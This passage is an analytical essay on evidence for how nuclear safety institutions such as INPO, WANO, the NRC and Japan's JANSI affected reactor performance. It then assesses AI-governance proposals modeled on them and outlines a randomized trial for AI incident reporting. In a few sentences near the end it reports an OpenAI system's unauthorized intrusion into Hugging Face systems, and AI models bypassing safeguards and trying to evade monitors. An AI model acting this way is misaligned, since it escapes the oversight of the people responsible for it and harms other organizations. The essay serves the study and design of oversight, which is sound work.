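Deregulation cannot explain the halving of outage risk between the late 1970s and 1991, because the first sale came eight years later. But some utilities already had financial incentives to perform well, under schemes that covered 60 reactors in 16 states at the end of 1990. From 1988, for instance, the owner of California's Diablo Canyon plant received a fixed price for every kilowatt-hour it produced, and output rose substantially. Studies at the time found mixed results for such schemes overall.

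For later years, the sales explain only part of the improvement. Average output rose from 75 percent of design capacity in the 1990s to 92 percent in the 2000s, a gain of 17 points. Since utilities sold 48 of the 103 reactors, even the main estimate implies a contribution to the industry average of no more than:

48 ÷ 103 × 10.2 ≈ 4.8 points

The average contribution over the decade was closer to 4 points, or about a quarter of the rise, because many reactors still had their old owners in the early years. The true share could be larger if the remaining utilities copied the new owners' methods, or if utilities began improving their plants in the 1990s because they expected competition. Davis and Wolfram found little sign of copying, since output at the unsold reactors was essentially flat during the 2000s.

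### Closing the worst plants

An industry's average can rise simply because its worst plants close. Suppose that eight plants run at 90 percent of capacity and two at 60 percent, for an average of 84. If the two weak plants close, the average rises to 90, although no plant has improved. In general:

increase in average = share of plants that close × (average of remaining plants − average of closed plants)

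In the example, that is 0.2 × (90 − 60), or 6 points. Closing a dangerous plant makes the public safer, but it is not evidence that inspections or training improved the remaining plants.

Davis and Wolfram's figures largely avoid this problem because they cover only reactors that were still open in 2000. These reactors' output rose from 61 percent of design capacity in the 1980s to 75 percent in the 1990s and 92 percent in the 2000s. Closures in the 1990s cannot have caused any of this rise, and no US reactor closed between 1998 and the study's completion in 2011.

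Closures could still have raised averages that cover every reactor, but probably not by much. Few reactors closed in the 1990s. Even if 10 out of 113 had closed, and those 10 had run 30 points below the rest, the average would have risen by only 2.7 points. If all 10 had stood idle while the others ran at 75 percent, the increase would have been about 7 points, well short of 17.

The closures since then could raise the average even less, because most reactors were already running well. About a dozen of the 104 reactors operating in 2011 have since closed. If 12 of the 104 had run at 80 percent and the others at 92, closing the 12 would have added 1.4 points to the average. Some plants closed because cheap natural gas had lowered the price of power, not because they ran badly, and closing a plant with an average record does not change the average.

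### Other reasons reactors run more

Most American reactors have to shut down to refuel, so their capacity factors depend heavily on how often they do it and how long it takes. Benson puts the average US refueling outage at 80 days in 1997 and 33 days in 2017. The table shows the most that a reactor could operate if it never shut down for any other reason:

| Time from one refueling to the next | 80-day outage | 33-day outage |
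|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 78% | 91% |
| 18 months | 85% | 94% |
| 24 months | 89% | 95% |

Moving from a 12-month to an 18-month refueling cycle would add about 7 percentage points with 80-day outages but only 3 with 33-day ones. On an 18-month cycle, shortening outages from 80 to 33 days would add almost 9 points. But 1997 was the worst year for refueling outages, so comparing it with 2017 exaggerates the long-term improvement.

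Plants also learned to do more maintenance while the reactor was running. Risk assessments showed which equipment they could take out of service without adding much danger, so less work had to wait for an outage. The NRC's maintenance rule, which took effect in 1996, required plants to monitor whether their maintenance was working. From 2000 the agency also required them to assess the risk of maintenance before starting it. The rule applied to both sold and unsold reactors, so it could help explain the general improvement but doesn't obviously explain the gap between them.

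Experience helped too, as engineers found and fixed faults in individual reactors and workers became better at operating and maintaining them. Benson adds that regulators kept reactors shut more often in the early decades, when the NRC was still revising its rules to deal with newly discovered hazards.

The NRC also allowed owners to run many reactors at higher power, approving 33 such increases in the 1990s and 81 in 2000–2009. These increases raise output as a share of original design capacity, the measure Davis and Wolfram use. They do not automatically raise the ordinary capacity factor, which compares output with the reactor's current maximum.

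Deregulation worked partly through some of these changes. Any plant could refuel faster, but a company selling at market prices had more to gain from doing so. Adding the full benefit of faster refueling to the full benefit of deregulation would therefore count some of the same improvement twice.

### Why capacity factor is a weak measure of safety

A plant's capacity factor depends mostly on how much time it spends on planned outages. Reactors were shut on about 9 percent of days in 1999–2009. Davis and Wolfram found that refueling outages made up 73 percent of that time, other manual shutdowns 24 percent and scrams only 2 percent. Eliminating every scram would have raised the average reactor's operating time by only about 0.2 percentage points, so a plant could have twice as many scrams as its neighbor and almost the same capacity factor.

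A plant can even score higher on this measure by making the more dangerous choice. An owner who shuts a reactor for 30 days to replace a suspect part loses about 8 percentage points of that year's capacity factor, while one who keeps it running loses nothing unless the part fails. At Davis-Besse, the hole in the reactor's lid grew for years while the plant was producing power. Output can also rise for reasons unrelated to how well a plant is run, and Karney found that environmental regulation indirectly increased it.

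A very low capacity factor is more informative, because it often means that equipment keeps failing or that regulators have found serious problems. Among plants that run more than 90 percent of the time, the differences may only reflect refueling schedules. A reactor that refuels every 18 months will go some calendar years without refueling, and a 33-day refueling outage lowers a year's capacity factor by 9 points.

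## Nuclear performance in other countries

INPO covered every American plant from the start, so the closest comparison group is plants in other countries. If INPO was the main reason American plants became more reliable, plants in countries without such a body should have improved less. If they improved as much before they had peer review, shared causes such as experience and better equipment would be a more likely explanation. A larger American gain would be harder to interpret, because American plants started from a low level and had more room to improve.

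### Six countries around the time of Three Mile Island

*International Comparison of LWR Performance* (Beckjord, Golay and colleagues, 1987) covers water-cooled reactors in six countries from 1975 to 1984. At that time INPO inspected only American plants, and WANO did not exist. The table shows the paper's results as percentages of full output. The last column, from Nuclear Engineering International's *Country averages as at end December 2000*, covers all of each country's reactors. That source leaves out the United States, so the American figure is the Nuclear Energy Institute's median for 2000, which measures availability rather than actual output.

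| Country | Pressurized water reactors, 1975–84 | Their losses to forced outages | Boiling water reactors, 1975–84 | All reactors, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 85.8 | 2.1 | 88.0 | 89.8 |
| Germany | 78.2 | 2.3 | 51.1 | 86.7 |
| France (1982–84) | 73.1 | 8.6 | – | 71.1 |
| Japan | 63.3 | 2.6 | 61.0 | 78.6 |
| United States | 60.2 | 12.5 | 58.0 | 91.1 |
| Sweden | 54.4 | 23.9 | 71.9 | 66.1 |

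Some of these averages cover very few reactors. Sweden had three pressurized water reactors. Germany had four boiling water reactors, and each was shut down for more than a year while workers replaced its pipes.

American pressurized water reactors averaged 64 percent of full output in 1975–1979 and 57 percent in 1980–1984. Japan's rose from 52 percent to nearly 70. A difference-in-differences estimate of INPO's effect would therefore be:

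(57 − 64) − (70 − 52) = −25 points

INPO obviously did not cause American plants to lose a quarter of their output. Shutdowns to meet safety requirements rose from 6.6 to 13.6 percent of potential output after the accident, and that increase accounts for the whole American decline. Beckjord and colleagues also thought INPO was probably too new to have affected the results. But even without the regulatory shutdowns, American performance would have been flat while Japan's improved greatly.

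Countries also recorded lost output differently. German engineers told the researchers that safety requirements reduced their output about as much as in the United States, but that they did the required work during scheduled outages and reported the lost output as scheduled.

These figures are good evidence that a country could make its reactors much more reliable without INPO, but they are only weak evidence of INPO's effect on American plants, because they come from before the years when INPO might have mattered most.

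### Sharing lessons without INPO

The other countries had their own ways of doing part of INPO's job. German plant managers met 10 to 12 times a year to exchange information, and the company that had built nearly all the country's reactors sent reports of problems to every plant. France had one national utility and one reactor supplier. Sweden's utilities had a joint safety board. In Japan, an industry-wide program to improve performance began in the mid-1970s. *Improving Nuclear Safety and Use* (Murakami and Anbumozhi, 2020) attributes Japan's gains to better quality control in design, frequent checks during operation, and replacing parts before they failed.

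American utilities, by contrast, were numerous and learned little from one another, though Beckjord and colleagues thought INPO had begun to change this. INPO may therefore have given a fragmented industry the shared learning that smaller, closer-knit ones already had. If so, other countries' progress without INPO doesn't show that American plants would have improved without it.

Governments exchanged information too. In April 1986, the month of the Chernobyl accident, the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), which serves the richer industrial countries, held a symposium in Tokyo on reducing scrams. The NEA later compiled scram figures from its members, according to its *Statistical data on reactor scrams* (1995). This work, as well as WANO's, may have contributed to any decline in scrams abroad.

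### The larger American gain

By 2000 American reactors had overtaken most others. Their lost output fell from about 40 percent to 9 percent, a reduction of more than three-quarters. Japan reduced its losses by just over two-fifths and Switzerland by about a quarter. The American gain was the largest in both percentage points and proportion, so a poor starting point doesn't fully explain it.

It still does not measure INPO's effect. American plants were also refueling faster and less often by then, and utilities had begun selling reactors to companies that lost money during every outage. IEA's *Nuclear Power in the OECD* (2001) reports that competitive electricity markets were encouraging operators to improve in most member countries, not only in the United States.

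Output also depends on how a country uses its reactors. White, of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), noted in the 1980s that France and Sweden reduced output when demand was low. This left their plants' output about 5 percent below what was available, so France's 71 percent in 2000 partly reflects deliberate reductions.

The records of Finland and South Korea are further reasons not to treat an American-style institute as essential. Their reactors ran at 91.6 and 87.5 percent in 2000. Finland, with only four reactors, had been among the leaders since the 1980s. Murakami and Anbumozhi suggest that small fleets perform well partly because losing even one reactor can seriously affect a country's electricity supply. Some industry experts from such countries told them that the good performance was due to market pressure.

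### WANO and the end of the comparison

After Chernobyl, operators set up WANO in 1989 to extend peer review and the sharing of operating experience worldwide. For most countries this was the first regular inspection by foreign operators, but it was weaker than the American system because WANO had no national regulator like the NRC behind it. *Challenges and Strategies for the Standardization of WANO Best Practices* (Zhou, Luo and Lee, 2026) describes how WANO reviews plants, analyzes events, trains staff and helps members, but depends on those members to turn its advice into routine practice.

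WANO's effect is almost impossible to isolate because its members operate nearly all of the world's reactors, more than 430 according to INPO's *Our history*. The only comparison available is with the period before WANO existed, when performance was already improving. Murakami and Anbumozhi put the world's average capacity factor at 50 to 60 percent in the 1970s and nearly 80 percent by the end of the 1990s, with the rise beginning in the 1980s. IAEA's *Energy Availability Factor Trend* shows little change since then, from 82.9 percent in 2006 to 83.8 percent in 2024. Plants that already run most of the time can't gain much more, so the small change doesn't mean WANO stopped working.

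WANO's members also perform very differently. In 2022–2024, unplanned losses were 0.4 percent of potential output in China, 4.9 percent in Finland and 15.2 percent in France, according to the IAEA's *Unplanned Capability Loss Factor*. France's losses fell from 22.5 percent in 2022 to 8.0 percent in 2024. Membership cannot explain differences among members or such a large change within two years. The quality of WANO's reviews might explain some of it, but WANO discloses little about their results, which is why Zhou and colleagues consider direct causal inference difficult.

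### Japan's reliable reactors

Japan shows most clearly why safety shouldn't be judged by routine reliability. Its pressurized water reactors lost only 2.6 percent of their output to forced outages in 1975–1984, and its boiling water reactors lost 1.4 percent. Planned work kept them idle for about a third of the year. Beckjord and colleagues thought these long maintenance periods helped keep unexpected failures rare.

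The pattern lasted for decades. Kainou (2009), in *A Comparison of Japanese and U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, found that preventable incidents requiring a shutdown were still less common in Japan than in the United States, but Japanese reactors ran only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for American ones. When Kainou counted all preventable incidents, including those that didn't require a shutdown, the two countries were almost equal, because American plants had improved and Japan's boiling water reactors had worsened.

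Planned outages explain much of the gap in output. Nuclear Engineering International's *Inside Japanese outages* puts the average refueling outage in Japan at 98 days, after about 13 months of operation. American reactors ran for about 18 months between refueling outages, which took less than half as long as Japan's. With no other shutdowns, a Japanese reactor could have run about 80 percent of the time and an American one about 93 percent. Japan's regulator did not allow maintenance on running reactors, so plants had to do that work during outages.

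Some signs of trouble did not show up in outage figures. Japan's capacity factor fell sharply in 2003 after false inspection records were exposed at Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Japan's operators belonged to WANO, but the country had no domestic body as strong as INPO.

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off Fukushima Daiichi's outside power. The tsunami that followed flooded its backup generators, and three reactor cores melted. Careful maintenance makes pumps and valves less likely to fail on an ordinary day, but it does not fix a seawall that is too low or generators placed where they can flood. A plant could therefore have very few scrams and still be badly exposed to a tsunami.

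A long record without a meltdown was not much reassurance either. Japan had accumulated 911 reactor-years of operation by the end of 2000 and roughly 1,440 by early 2011. With no meltdowns in that time, the usual 95 percent upper limit on the risk is:

3 ÷ 1,440 ≈ 1 in 480 per reactor-year

For a fleet of 54 reactors, that would be a meltdown about every nine years. The record could therefore have come from either very safe reactors or quite dangerous ones.

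### What Japan changed

According to Zhou and colleagues, the Japanese industry concluded that its failure went beyond technical defenses and regulation. Operators had aimed to meet the minimum requirements when they should have learned from experience elsewhere and set themselves higher standards. Researchers studying the accident also stressed regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees, and organizational inertia. WANO's reviews had not overcome these problems, though that doesn't show whether the reviews had prevented others.

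In November 2012 Japan's nuclear industry founded the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute (JANSI), modeled partly on INPO. JANSI reviews plants, tracks the weaknesses it finds and compares operators with one another. It can urge a plant that lags behind its peers to request help. It also monitors performance data between reviews, through a system linked to WANO's, so it can step in before the next review.

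Much of this work concerns how people run a plant, including teamwork in simulators and safety culture, so it might not have corrected an underestimate of how high a tsunami could be. Japan's government has addressed that danger more directly by requiring operators, since December 2013, to assess their plants' risks every five years. The assessments for restarted reactors cover earthquakes and tsunamis.

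JANSI's effect on safety will be difficult to measure, because Japan also got a new regulator and new reactor equipment around the same time, and most of its reactors stopped operating. Japan's nuclear capacity factor was zero in 2014, and only nine reactors were running by about 2019. Those nine had passed a long safety review, so comparing them with the whole fleet of 2010 would mix JANSI's effect with the effects of the changes the review required.

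Calculated risks can't settle the question. *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants "So Safe"?* (Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares published estimates of how often reactors would suffer core damage. The average was 2.5 per million reactor-years for 11 Japanese reactors and 23.6 for 26 American ones of the same generation. The researchers warn against reading this as a ninefold difference in safety. Japanese analysts often assume lower equipment failure rates, and an earlier study found that the special emergency facilities added after Fukushima cut the risk by only about half. The comparison also leaves out earthquakes and tsunamis, because it covers only failures that start inside the plant.

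### Accident rates before and after disasters

Pooling all countries gives researchers more reactor-years but still very few severe accidents. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl happened in the ten years before WANO's founding, and Fukushima is the only comparable accident in the 37 years from 1989 to 2025. This apparently large improvement could be due to chance. If the average number of accidents per year worldwide had stayed constant, there would still be about a 12 percent chance that at least two of the three would fall in the first ten years.

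Fewer reactors were operating in the early years, which makes the early accidents more surprising. But the count starts in 1979 because of Three Mile Island, so the earlier period is guaranteed to include an accident. Regression to the mean causes the same problem in any study that counts a disaster as part of the "before" period.

Lesser incidents are common enough to analyze statistically, but the records are uneven. An IAEA database holds about 4,000 events worldwide, and only about 400 have a score on the international severity scale. As with pilots' reports, the counts depend partly on reporting habits, which differ between countries. These habits can also change after a disaster, which makes it hard to tell whether safety changed.

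### Local monitoring in France

A French study tried to separate safety from reporting. Since 2006, French policy has been for local commissions of elected officials and knowledgeable residents to monitor nuclear plants. The commissions meet plant managers two or three times a year. They can hire independent experts and inform the public, but they have no power over the plant. Their annual budgets range from about €5,000 to €200,000.

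Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017), in *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety*, used those budgets to measure how closely each commission watched its plant. A simple comparison could mislead because a badly run plant might attract a better-funded commission. They therefore used only the variation in budgets that they could predict from errors in local governments' financial forecasts two years earlier. Such errors can affect a commission's budget but should not directly affect a reactor.

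The study covers 2007–2015 and gives each reactor its own baseline. In its main result, another €1,000 for a commission led to about 1 percent more reported safety events. Output lost to unplanned maintenance and unexpected stops did not measurably change. Bizet and colleagues conclude that monitoring made managers more open about safety events without making them more careful.

Both halves of that conclusion are uncertain. The 1 percent estimate is not statistically significant. Without separate baselines for each reactor, the estimate is significant but only about 0.35 percent.

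When monitoring was closer, plants also had fewer unplanned uses of emergency safety systems, which the researchers assume managers always detect and report. They take the drop as a sign that managers felt more pressure to avoid reportable events, but the plants may also have become somewhat safer. The number of automatic shutdowns, which the researchers assume managers also cannot hide, did not measurably change.

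## Proposals to copy these institutions for AI

Several recent proposals for governing AI are modeled on aviation or nuclear institutions. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a former safety lead at OpenAI argued for regulating AI like nuclear power plants, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning." More detailed proposals would copy ASRS, government regulators or industry bodies like INPO. Most of these take the original institution's success for granted.

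### What the proposals would copy

The proposal most like ASRS is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which contributors from Cisco, NVIDIA, Hugging Face and other companies drafted in August 2026. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), it would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, notify affected organizations and develop guidance. Government agencies could join only as "non-controlling observers," according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

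*Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (Robusto, 2025) proposes a government database run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does not regulate companies, much as NASA runs ASRS. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews reporting in nine industries and calls ASRS the "gold standard" for voluntary systems run by a non-regulator.

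Other proposals would copy government powers. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) bases its proposal on the response to plane crashes, in which the NTSB investigates with full access to records and the FAA then issues new rules. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would place federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, an approach modeled on the oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), the law professor Cass Sunstein calls for a new regulator and cites the NRC as a precedent.

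*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws eight lessons for industry bodies from aviation and nuclear power. Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* presents the nuclear industry's self-regulation as a blueprint for AI.

### The evidence behind the claims

The table compares what six of these proposals claim about the original institutions with the support they offer and the best evidence available.

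| Proposal | Claim about the original | Support offered | Best evidence available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux Foundation | ASRS lets the industry "learn and improve" | None | Individual fixes |
| Robusto | ASRS has "achieved success" | A link to ASRS's own summary | Individual fixes |
| Wei and Heim | NASA's role helped people trust ASRS | Research on aviation reporting | Process evidence, including distrust of the FAA's earlier program |
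| Simpson and colleagues | Industry consortia "have been key to improving safety outcomes" | Expert assessments, incident statistics, case histories and other documents | Cases for INPO; before-and-after figures for CAST |
| *AI threats to national security* | The NRC's response to a 1975 fire led to new safety rules | NRC documents | Process evidence from that case |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Its methods are "proven tools" | None | For the NRC, a before-and-after fall in reactor outages, with no comparison group |

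The narrower claims have the best support. After the fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, the NRC began a research program that led to new fire rules in 1980. This shows that an investigation can change what plants must do, but not how many fires the rules prevented.

Broad claims about what these institutions achieved go much further than the evidence. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan credit risk management frameworks with making nuclear energy and aviation "so safe," but no study has separated the effect of those frameworks from that of better machines and longer experience. ASRS concentrates on events that did not end in an accident, though the Linux Foundation describes it as a system for responding to flight accidents.

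*Beyond Training* (2026) argues that incident reporting tends to fail unless operators, regulators and investigators are separate, because operators suppress reports or regulators politicize them. This is plausible, but separation isn't enough. American aviation had separate operators, regulators and investigators before the 2025 collision over the Potomac, yet the helicopter route stayed where it was despite years of warnings.

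Sunstein's argument depends less on the historical record. He argues that current risks and public concern justify a regulator, and uses existing agencies mainly to discuss how to design one. Weak evidence about the NRC's effect on safety therefore does little to undermine his case.

### An objection to copying ASRS

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, once reported himself to ASRS after a garbled radio call led him to fly through the edge of restricted airspace. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, he calls the comparison between ASRS and SAFE sound, but notes that SAFE has no public body in the role NASA plays for ASRS. He also wants SAFE's lessons to be public by default, so that developers who aren't members don't repeat mistakes that members already understand.

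A reader, Justin Philip Flores, replied that the comparison has deeper problems. Pilots report partly because it earns them limited immunity, which lawmakers would be reluctant to offer AI companies. Air traffic controllers can also see what aircraft are doing without relying on reports, but an AI oversight body would depend on what companies choose to disclose.

The immunity problem is serious because ASRS protects individuals, while SAFE's members would mostly be organizations. A closer precedent is the FAA's disclosure program for companies, under which Southwest kept flying aircraft that had missed required inspections. Protecting individual employees would be easier to defend. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out that European aviation rules combine mandatory reporting with non-punitive treatment of the person who reports, so a government can protect people who report without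 making all reports optional.

Flores's point about visibility applies mainly to incidents that stay inside a company. He mentions an intrusion by OpenAI's system that Hugging Face detected and contained on July 16, five days before OpenAI disclosed it. The target of an attack may notice it without a report, but nobody outside a company can see an agent evade a monitor on the company's own computers.

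### Whether the conditions hold for AI companies

INPO's members feared that an accident at one plant would hurt them all. Bhardwaj calls AI companies "hostages of one another" too, but he is partly describing a race, in which one company's recklessness may compel others to follow. A nuclear utility, by contrast, had little to gain from copying a careless neighbor, and in 1980 most utilities did not compete for customers.

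An AI disaster could turn the public against the whole industry, so it is reasonable for AI companies to share some fear of one. But INPO relied on more than fear. According to Devanney, a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. An AI body might need a similar penalty for staying out, such as large customers refusing to buy from non-members.

INPO was also backed by a regulator, the NRC, and its warnings at Peach Bottom failed until the NRC closed the plant. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a White House commission considered an INPO-style body for offshore drilling. The commission's co-chairman said any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation, Claims Journal reported.

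American AI policy may take a similar approach. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported that the AI industry and the administration could soon settle on a body like FINRA, which the securities industry funds to police stockbrokers. FINRA answers to a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. An AI body without a similar regulator above it would lack the government power that mattered at Peach Bottom.

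Agreed measures of failure are harder to find in AI than in aviation. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) gives the example of a small cockpit fire, which aviation counts as an incident if the crew quickly puts it out but as an accident if it burns someone. The paper adds that aviation accidents share a well-defined setting, while people can apply AI to almost anything. In July 2025, Wei and Heim found no consensus definition of an AI incident, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still treats the proper scope of mandatory reporting as an open question.

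Loose definitions make evasion easier. Wei and Heim cite Kesari's study of state data-breach reporting laws. Where the law exempted encrypted data, companies did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. SAFE's draft definition is more specific than many. Members would have to report, for example, an AI system that accessed another organization's systems without authorization.

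Harmless precursors seem to be frequent. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1 percent caused major harm. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of problematic actions by AI models, including bypassing safeguards and trying to evade monitors, according to an Axios story relayed in nuclear-news' *AI giants probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026).

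Some of these incidents came from tests designed to provoke bad behavior, so the total does not show how often models misbehave in ordinary use. People also learn little from precursors until someone works out what caused them, and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that AI incident databases lack investigators like those in aviation. Precursors must also resemble the feared disaster to be informative about it. Japan's few reactor shutdowns gave no warning about the tsunami, and a chatbot's factual mistakes may give no warning about an AI system escaping control.

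Slow technical change is the condition that AI meets least well. American airlines flew many of the same aircraft models in 1996 as in 1980, so a lesson could stay useful for decades. AI companies replace their leading models far faster, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the risks of future generations are less clear than those of current ones. Lessons about what agents may access and how people monitor them should last longer than lessons about one model's quirks.

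### Introducing a scheme so that its effect can be measured

Founders of new AI institutions can still collect the data that ASRS and INPO lack. They would need measurements from before the institution launches and a comparison group of organizations that join later.

Staggered adoption can also be practical. The behavioral scientist Gleb Tsipursky suggests that Australia start a register of AI near misses that at first covers only government agencies and high-impact systems, test a common form, and then expand. But if the organizations with the worst recent records joined first, regression to the mean could make the register look more effective than it is. Choosing the order by lottery would avoid this.

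Kesari's study shows that researchers can measure the effect of a reporting rule. Laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1 percent. Because the complaints came from consumers, the measure didn't depend on companies' willingness to report. However, Wei and Heim suggest that the laws may have worked by deterring unsafe practices, so the result weakly supports a confidential system without penalties.

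### An example with 40 organizations

Suppose 40 organizations that use AI agents want to join a confidential reporting scheme. Its founders decide in advance that the main outcome will be how often agents gain unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

1. For six months before the launch, all 40 organizations keep complete logs of what their agents do.
2. Independent auditors check a random sample of 50,000 agent tasks from each organization and count the unauthorized accesses.
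3. A lottery picks 20 organizations to join immediately. The other 20 wait six months but keep the same logs.
4. Before the second group joins, the auditors check another sample of the same size, using the same definition.

These are some invented results:

| Group | Incidents in the sample before launch | Incidents in the sample after launch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined immediately | 200 | 90 | −55% |
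| Still waiting | 200 | 150 | −25% |

A simple before-and-after comparison would credit the scheme with the whole 55 percent fall. But incidents also fell by 25 percent at the organizations that were still waiting, perhaps because new models behaved better. Comparing the two groups gives:

relative change = (90 ÷ 200) ÷ (150 ÷ 200) = 0.60

The scheme therefore appears to have reduced incidents by 40 percent. If the incidents were independent, the 95 percent interval would be a reduction of 17 to 57 percent. But one faulty agent could cause dozens of incidents, so the analysis should treat each organization as one unit. This would probably widen the interval.

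The scheme's own reports could not show this improvement, because their number would rise from zero while the danger fell. The audits would also show what share of incidents members reported. There is a precedent in aviation, where one study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft.

Choosing the main outcome in advance prevents the founders from picking a flattering one later. If the scheme had no effect and they tested 20 unrelated outcomes, they would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one statistically significant change. They should also keep the outcome's definition fixed during the trial, even if they want to revise it because of new models.

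Outside researchers would need the logs, the membership dates and a record of what happened after each alert. SAFE's draft already requires members to preserve prompts, records of agents' actions and other evidence from incidents. But researchers would also need logs of ordinary tasks, because they couldn't find unreported incidents from incident files alone. They should be free to publish unfavorable results, with names removed where necessary. Otherwise outsiders would have to rely on the scheme's own account of its success, as they largely do with INPO's ratings.

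Accascina wants the scheme's lessons to be public, but then the waiting organizations could use them too, and the trial's comparison would miss that part of the benefit. It would be wrong to withhold an urgent warning to make the trial cleaner. The founders could publish less urgent lessons in an order chosen by lottery, then check whether each type of incident becomes less common after the lesson about it comes out, using the other types as the comparison group.

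This design would not work as well for examiners inside the most advanced AI companies, because there are too few companies to divide into two groups. The government could instead randomize which products the examiners review first and measure how quickly each company fixes known weaknesses. Faster fixes would show that the examiners changed what companies do, but not whether they prevented accidents. CRM training also changed behavior, and no one has established how many airline accidents it prevented.
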